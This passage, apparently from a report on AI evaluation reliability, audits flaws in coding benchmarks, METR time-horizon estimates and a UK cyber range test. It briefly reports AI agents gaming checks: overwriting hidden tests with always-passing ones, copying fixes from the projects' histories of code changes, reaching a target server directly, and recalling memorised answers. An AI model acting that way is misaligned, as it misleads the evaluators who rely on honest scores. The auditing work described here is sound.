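Most of the added tests were redundant. With about 16 selected tests per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score with all 764. Tests that catch mistakes programmers actually make are far more useful than a large number of similar tests.

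Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December because of missing brackets. EvalPlus grades programs by comparing their outputs with those of the reference solutions, so the researchers had to rewrite these solutions before they could trust the new tests.

### SWE-bench Verified

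In 2024, OpenAI and 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and discarded the 68.3% of tasks with a serious problem. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

In one unfair task, a function in the scikit-learn library ignored a setting named "copy". The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

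GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new benchmark and 16% on the original. The new set had more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible ones. Epoch AI cited the three-person review as one reason it was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed.

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

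- In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.
- Seven had other problems.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of them. Flawed items are overrepresented among those that models fail, as in Guo's ImageNet audit, so applying the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark, which gives about 297 flawed tasks, would overstate the total. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, likewise warn that this sample can't show how common flaws are in the full set. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are less likely to be impossible, since its solutions passed their tests, though some of those solutions may have been wrong.

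A task from the pylint project illustrates the most common flaw. In the issue, a user asks for diagrams of a program to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the import fails and the patch gets no credit.

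In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests check fixes for three separate issues with one function, but the task description contains only one of them. The developers had fixed all three in a single set of changes. Models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

### When models remember the solutions

SWE-bench's projects, issues and fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns, trying to get them to recall details. Each model reproduced parts of the developers' fix or the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than its identification number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how much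 that raised their scores.

Contamination distorts results most when the tests are also flawed. A capable model can pass a fair task without having memorized the answer. On the pylint task, though, a model that has memorized the function's name has a large advantage over one that has to guess it, so the test measures exposure to the answer more than programming skill.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

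An agent can also find the solution in the task itself. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches that one agent wrote for SWE-bench tasks. In about a third of the cases, the issue text contained the complete solution.

Newly written tasks prevent memorisation but can still have weak tests, and good tests don't show whether a model remembered the solution. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking for weak tests and memorisation separately.

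### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks in several programming languages. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts and the errors they produced, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

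The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times before a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

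The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The engineers were also more likely to find several flaws in one task.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate audits, because the engineers could read the automatic analysis after forming their own opinion. Both reviews also examined only flagged tasks, so neither measured how often its reviewers would call a sound task broken. They could have measured this by including some unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

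The other 445 tasks got no such review, and both percentages are calculated as if all of them were sound. If 10% of them were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would greatly reduce this uncertainty.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, but the highest possible score would be 72.6% if all 200 broken tasks were impossible. Some of these tasks have tests that are too easy to pass, and in others a model may guess or remember the unstated requirement. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score by simply dividing it by the share of sound tasks.

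The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes.

### Incorrect patches that pass

In the 2024 review, developers rated whether tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that accepted wrong ones only as a general comment. The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model often failed. Both were therefore better at finding tests that reject valid solutions than tests that accept wrong ones.

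The PatchDiff study looked for incorrect patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. It ran all of the developers' available tests, rather than only those the benchmark uses, on 877 patches that had passed. According to Wu and colleagues, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one Django task, a database password must be passed to another program as text. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password was stored as a number.

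With the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. The change in score is more informative than the change in rank, because only 3.2 points separated first place from fifth after the correction, and a 500-task benchmark usually can't detect a difference that small.

In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each accepted patch from the developers' fix, and overturned 26.8% of the patches. These three rates come from different sets of patches, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much more a harder search finds. A patch can also behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. In the PatchDiff study, researchers manually examined 77 patches whose behavior differed, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

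Wrongly passed and wrongly failed solutions can cancel out, leaving a total score that looks plausible. The top agent in the *SWE-ABS* study originally passed 394 of 500 tasks, but stronger tests rejected 83 of those solutions. Suppose the agent had also written correct solutions to all 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, and the original tests had rejected every one. Its true score would be 78.6%, close to the recorded 78.8%, even though the original tests had misjudged 165 tasks.

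SWE-Bench Pro has the same weakness. On a sample of 150 tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop on the full benchmark would be smaller. Still, the result suggests weak tests are more common than OpenAI's figures of 4.1% and 9.4% imply.

### Graders that accept empty answers

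*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) re-examined a study that asked language models to judge whether programs were correct. For programs from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the study's checking code defined its tests but never ran them. When six newer models also had to explain and fix the faults, they seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels. The rate was 5.9% on audited programs with corrected labels. The study's 533 pairs of MBPP programs also covered only 91 different problems, so one wrong label could count several times.

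Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. They used it to check whether an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had problems with the first requirement and seven with the second. The table shows some of the errors they measured, including two in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they later repaired.

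| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is impossible by design | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer (software work) | The agent can replace the hidden tests with one that always passes | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
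| CVE-Bench, database attacks | A command in the log counts as a successful attack even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, outbound requests | The agent can contact the target server directly instead of attacking the website | 10 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it scores 38%, more than the 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

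The GPT-4o agent may have read the rules and refused some requests for the right reason, so its score wasn't necessarily 38 points too high. An agent that correctly refuses a request leaves the database in the same final state as one that does nothing. To tell them apart, the grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

### How to check a task

The simplest check is to run the grader on a reference solution, which should pass, and on untouched code or an empty response, which should fail. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes how this check works in ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which agents rebuild programs they can run but whose code they can't read. Every test has to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one. This check would catch tests that never run, and it would show that τ-bench rewards agents for doing nothing.

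This basic check wouldn't catch the pylint flaw, because the developers' fix contains `get_annotation`. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how much the check can miss by judging automatically written tests against many different patches for each of 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best main setup produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix for 59.3% of tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.2% of tasks. The patch labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, so some are probably wrong.

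Checking a task's grader requires several correct solutions, written by people or models who have seen the description but not the reference solution or the tests. If a grader rejects half of all valid solutions, there is a 97% chance that it will reject at least one of five independent ones. If it rejects one in ten, the chance is only 41%. Solutions from the same model provide less evidence because they are likely to reflect the same choices.

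When the grader rejects one of these solutions, a reviewer has to decide whether the solution or the test is wrong. This can be difficult even for experts. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Reviewers should base the decision on the written requirements and be able to mark a case as unresolved. If they can't decide from the requirements, the task description needs more detail or the task should be removed.

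The grader also needs to be tested on deliberately wrong solutions that look plausible. A patch might fix the example in the issue but ignore other inputs, or change one function without updating the code that depends on it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives a Django example in which a patch changes how the software escapes special characters but omits a necessary change to the code that processes links. The patch passes all the existing tests.

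Such wrong solutions helped Yu and colleagues write better tests. Their first set of new tests exposed at least one wrongly accepted patch in 190 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that no test had run raised the count only to 198. Adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches, and loosening tests that rejected valid ones, raised it to 251. Stronger tests need checking too. A manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 tasks were too closely tied to the reference solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

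Finally, auditors should read transcripts of the agents' work, including successful runs. A transcript may show that an agent passed by copying an old fix, remembering a parameter name or overwriting the tests, which the pass alone doesn't reveal. Suspicious patterns in the results help auditors decide which transcripts to read first. In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of attack, and traced this to the server that agents could contact directly.

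Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should publish the results of such checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Removing bad tasks usually reduces precision only slightly. Without the 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found, SWE-bench Verified would have 418 tasks, and the standard error at 80% accuracy would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points.

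## Case studies: conclusions drawn from a few expensive tasks

A benchmark of 500 coding tasks can lose 82 flawed ones and still give a fairly precise score. Evaluations of the hardest tasks are too small to lose that many. The top tier of FrontierMath started with 50 problems, and the UK AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing a single simulated computer network.

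Evaluators usually settle for a few dozen long tasks, mainly because each one takes so much work to prepare. Somebody has to write the task, make sure it has a solution, build a grader for it and often find out how long a skilled person takes. Timing four experts on each of 300 twelve-hour tasks would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person, even if every attempt succeeded.

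### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit. Its chart of AI progress helped to start the campaign for slowing AI development, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The chart plots each system's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A system's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The human time indicates how difficult the tasks are; the system is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

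METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time its tasks take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

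Each AI system makes about six attempts at every task, and an automatic grader passes or fails each one. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

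A 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The precision of a time horizon therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

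### Doubling the number of long tasks

By late 2025, the leading AI systems could complete tasks of a length that METR's test set had few of. In *How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong user shash42 complained that conclusions about these systems rested on 14 tasks in the relevant range, only six of which took between two and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed all six, but the Wilson interval for that result extends to a success rate of 39%. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in that skill. The topics were public, so a developer could also have raised its model's measured time horizon by training on such contests.

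METR revised the test in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed 15 of the original tasks and updated 53, so it changed or dropped 40% of them, usually because the instructions were confusing, the grading was faulty or there was an easy way to cheat.

| System | Horizon in minutes, 170 tasks (95% interval) | Horizon in minutes, 228 tasks (95% interval) |
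|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |

The revision reduced the ratio of the top to the bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 11.5 to 4.3. This made the interval about 40% narrower on the chart's logarithmic scale, compared with the reduction of about 33% expected from the square-root rule for 2.2 times as many long tasks. Most of the new estimates were inside the old intervals, but the GPT-4 estimate in the table was just below its old interval.

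The human times for the extra tasks were less reliable. METR had measured times for six of the original 14 long tasks but only five of the new 31, and estimated the rest. Its intervals account for the choice of tasks and variation between runs, but they treat every human time as exact. The intervals became narrower even though a larger share of the long tasks had estimated times.

### A 12-hour horizon from tasks of up to 30 hours

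METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

The interval is so wide partly because the fitted curve is shallow, which means a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is only a little over an hour, which implies a success rate of about 56% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. If the model solved 40% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be six hours. A drop of that size could be due to chance, since a success rate measured on 31 tasks has a standard error of about nine points.

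In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry showed that the result also depends on the shape of the curve. He counted every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. It then crosses 50% success at a longer task length, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain that end of the curve.

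Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and the results generally stayed within METR's intervals. Comparisons between systems seem less sensitive to the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used both METR's curve and an exponential one to analyse results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two methods gave very similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

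The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, and the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the 40% drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

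In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Other test suites also become unreliable near their upper end. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well GPT-6 Astra does when it can't write out its reasoning. The model solved nearly everything in the suite, so the estimate of its time horizon ranged from eight minutes to an hour.

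### Errors in the human times

METR measures AI systems by how long tasks take humans, and those times are quite noisy. Barry compared people who completed the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor is four.

This noise probably inflates the highest horizons. The largest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high, so many of the tasks that METR lists as longest are probably shorter than listed. A rough correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but Barry put little weight on the exact figure and couldn't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%.

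*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), found another error in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. If most people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. In this reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

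These corrections leave considerable doubt about any one system's horizon. The doubling time, the time the leading horizon takes to double, was far more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

### Why the trend is firmer than its points

An error of a factor of two in METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would change the doubling time since GPT-4 by less than a fifth, because the total rise is so much larger. On the revised tasks, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold rise, or about 6.5 doublings in 32 months, which is one every 4.9 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were only half as long, there would have been 5.5 doublings, or one every 5.8 months.

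An error that affects every system equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve all the horizons and move the line on the chart down without changing its slope.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who helped devise the time-horizon measure, wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, and he considered the slope of the long-run trend the important result.

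Errors that grow with task length could still distort the trend. Most of the human times for long tasks are expert estimates, and recent systems' horizons depend heavily on those tasks. If experts overestimated the times only for long tasks, recent progress looks faster than it was. Kwa credits this point to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Their quick times would make those tasks look too short and progress too slow. The public data aren't enough to test this, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for more.

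Changing the tasks can also change the slope. For systems released since 2023, the January revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both versions show rapid exponential growth, but extending the trends by two years gives about 4.4 doublings under the original version and 5.6 under the revised one.

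METR models a task's difficulty for AI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

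Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two approaches give almost the same results for the strongest systems. The objection therefore affects the older part of the chart most. It could also affect the newer part if tasks longer than a day turn out to have their own flat or steep region.

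Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each system's ability without using human task times, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. This suggests that the chart records relative ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful.

It is unclear how far the trend extends beyond software. Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. More software tasks would make METR's estimates more precise but would not reduce that gap.

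### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

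In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR's staff judged whether the designs were useful, and researchers elsewhere might want different evaluations. A second group could score the same designs without knowing the first group's verdicts, to measure how much the result depends on the judges.

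Measuring high reliability takes even more tasks. Kwa estimates that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, in line with the rule of three. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system would score only 98%, so its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Some studies use only one task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot for a new method, each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same model-training program. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the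 two models on that program. More participants would make the comparison more precise, but it would still cover only one task, which is little evidence about research tasks in general.

### When one case is enough

One success can settle a claim that something is possible, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but only if the success was checked correctly. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, and a system makes 1,000 attempts at something it can't do. The chance that the grader accepts at least one of them is about 63%. That error rate would hardly affect an average score, but here it is likely to produce a false discovery. An evaluator who finds a single success should therefore verify it with a method other than the original grader.

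The claim also has to match what happened. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that people working with Fable could refute the conjecture, but not that Fable could have done it without them or that the same approach would work on another conjecture.

### A simulated network that two models broke into

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. In its earlier ranges, the institute planted a weak route for models to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no planted route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help.

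GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. These results show that both models can repeatedly compromise a hardened network under the conditions of the test. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, so GPT-6.2 Astra would very probably succeed in most further attempts on this network.

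That interval doesn't apply to other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways this target differs from a real network. Nobody was monitoring it or responding to the attacks. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than it intended, although they had no login details.

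Because of the setup error, the institute regards the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold inside the network, so they don't establish that the models could have got in from outside. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Reports of the test also emphasized its most striking run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from the fastest of the 12 times, 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The article gives the median successful run as 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run is good evidence of what the model can do on a good attempt, but the median is a better guide to what a user should expect. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

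The ranges show that progress was quick, but they can't measure its rate, which METR's chart is meant to do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route. Zero Energy is significantly harder, but the institute can't quantify the difference.

### What a failure leaves open

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. The institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger text allowance or different prompts.

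Chance alone can also hide an ability, and an unreliable ability can still be dangerous. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once.

The fault can also lie in how the evaluator ran the test. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks than they had with the old version. METR now tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks to find software that suits it and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model ran out of tokens before it could finish.

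Sometimes a model fails because the task is impossible, as many of the flawed coding tasks were. The Astra models succeeded at Zero Energy, so that task is possible, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more informative than it would have been alone. It shows that the older model was worse at this task in the institute's setup. To argue that the model lacked the ability altogether, the institute would have to vary the prompts, tools and time limits, and show that the same methods bring out the model's abilities on slightly easier networks.

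## Surveys of published evaluations and the standards set for them

Audits and case studies show what went wrong in particular evaluations. Literature reviews cover many more evaluations in less depth and can show how often researchers report what readers need to judge a result.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out those that didn't fit the review's criteria, leaving 522, from which 29 experts chose the final 445 by hand.

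Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had to judge for themselves whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance.

The 16.0% figure has its own measurement error. One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second expert did the same for 46 papers. Their agreement, averaged over 30 questions, was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the same answer on about 76% of papers. If each expert made random mistakes at the rate this implies, about 14%, a recorded 16% could come from a true share of only 3%. The true share is probably much closer to 16%, because 0.52 is an average and a significance test is easier to spot than something like a contested definition.

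Few of the benchmarks used the random samples that the standard formulas assume. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of them and was the only method in 7.0%. The builders of 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the AIME as an example of the problem. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Adding problems from past contests would narrow the margin of error without fixing this.

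The review also found that exact matching against a listed answer contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, so those scores depend partly on the answer key. It found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which can carry errors in the old answer keys into new tests.

The review covers only conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its papers all predate 2025, so it can't show whether recent advice on statistics has changed practice.

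### Three other reviews

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller review, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices. It similarly found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. The researchers found these publications by starting from well-cited critiques and following their references and later citations. They grouped the complaints into nine kinds, including poor data collection and labelling, and failure to separate signal from noise. A 2021 review they describe had already listed label errors and test-set size among the ways benchmarks fail.

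More than half of the publications appeared in 2023 or later, so criticism of benchmarks has grown quickly. The collection can't show how common any fault is, though, because a paper had to criticize benchmarks to be included.

For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 416 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They kept 158 after dropping, among others, those with results for fewer than three models. The index combines three scores with roughly equal weight: how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how many capable models report a result on it.

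None of the three scores takes into account the number of items or a check of the answer key. The index treats two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst models. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, that threshold is less than half a point, while one problem is worth 0.6 points. The index therefore treats any two models that solve different numbers of problems as different, although a paired comparison on HumanEval typically needs a gap of about 11 points to tell two models apart.

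Wrong answer keys can also make a benchmark look healthier, because the index counts any marks that models lose to them as room for improvement. Reviewers have disputed many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the top-ranked benchmark.

The index is more useful as a record of what developers report. AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems, appears in the results of 61 of the 117 models. Humanity's Last Exam appears in the results of 56, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, in those of 47.

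### What surveys of papers cannot count

A survey can establish how many papers omit a margin of error, but not how many reach a wrong conclusion. If one system leads another by 30 points on 1,000 items, it is almost certainly better on such items, even if the paper reports no significance test. A carefully calculated interval, meanwhile, does not correct for a faulty answer key that has lowered the score by ten points.

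To count wrong conclusions, researchers would have to get the item-by-item results, redo the statistics and audit the answer keys. Kotawala redid the statistics for 40 comparisons of small models and found that 11 had too few items. A similar figure can't be inferred from the 84% of papers without statistics, because that group includes both large, obvious differences and small, doubtful ones.

### What current guidance asks for

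The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist for each paper. It includes a question about error bars, to which they may answer "no" and explain why. Bean and colleagues propose a more detailed checklist for benchmark builders and suggest publishing it as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reports on dangerous capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The standard applies only to how well a test is reported, so a developer could fully meet it with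 a weak test.

The table compares these two checklists with guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of measurement bodies, and from NIST.

| Guidance | Number of items | Margin of error | Checks on answers and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | State it and justify the statistical power | For all main scores | Verify the quality of every item |
| McCaslin and colleagues | State it | Give it, with the number of runs | Describe quality control of the grading criteria, and any comparison of an automatic grader with people |
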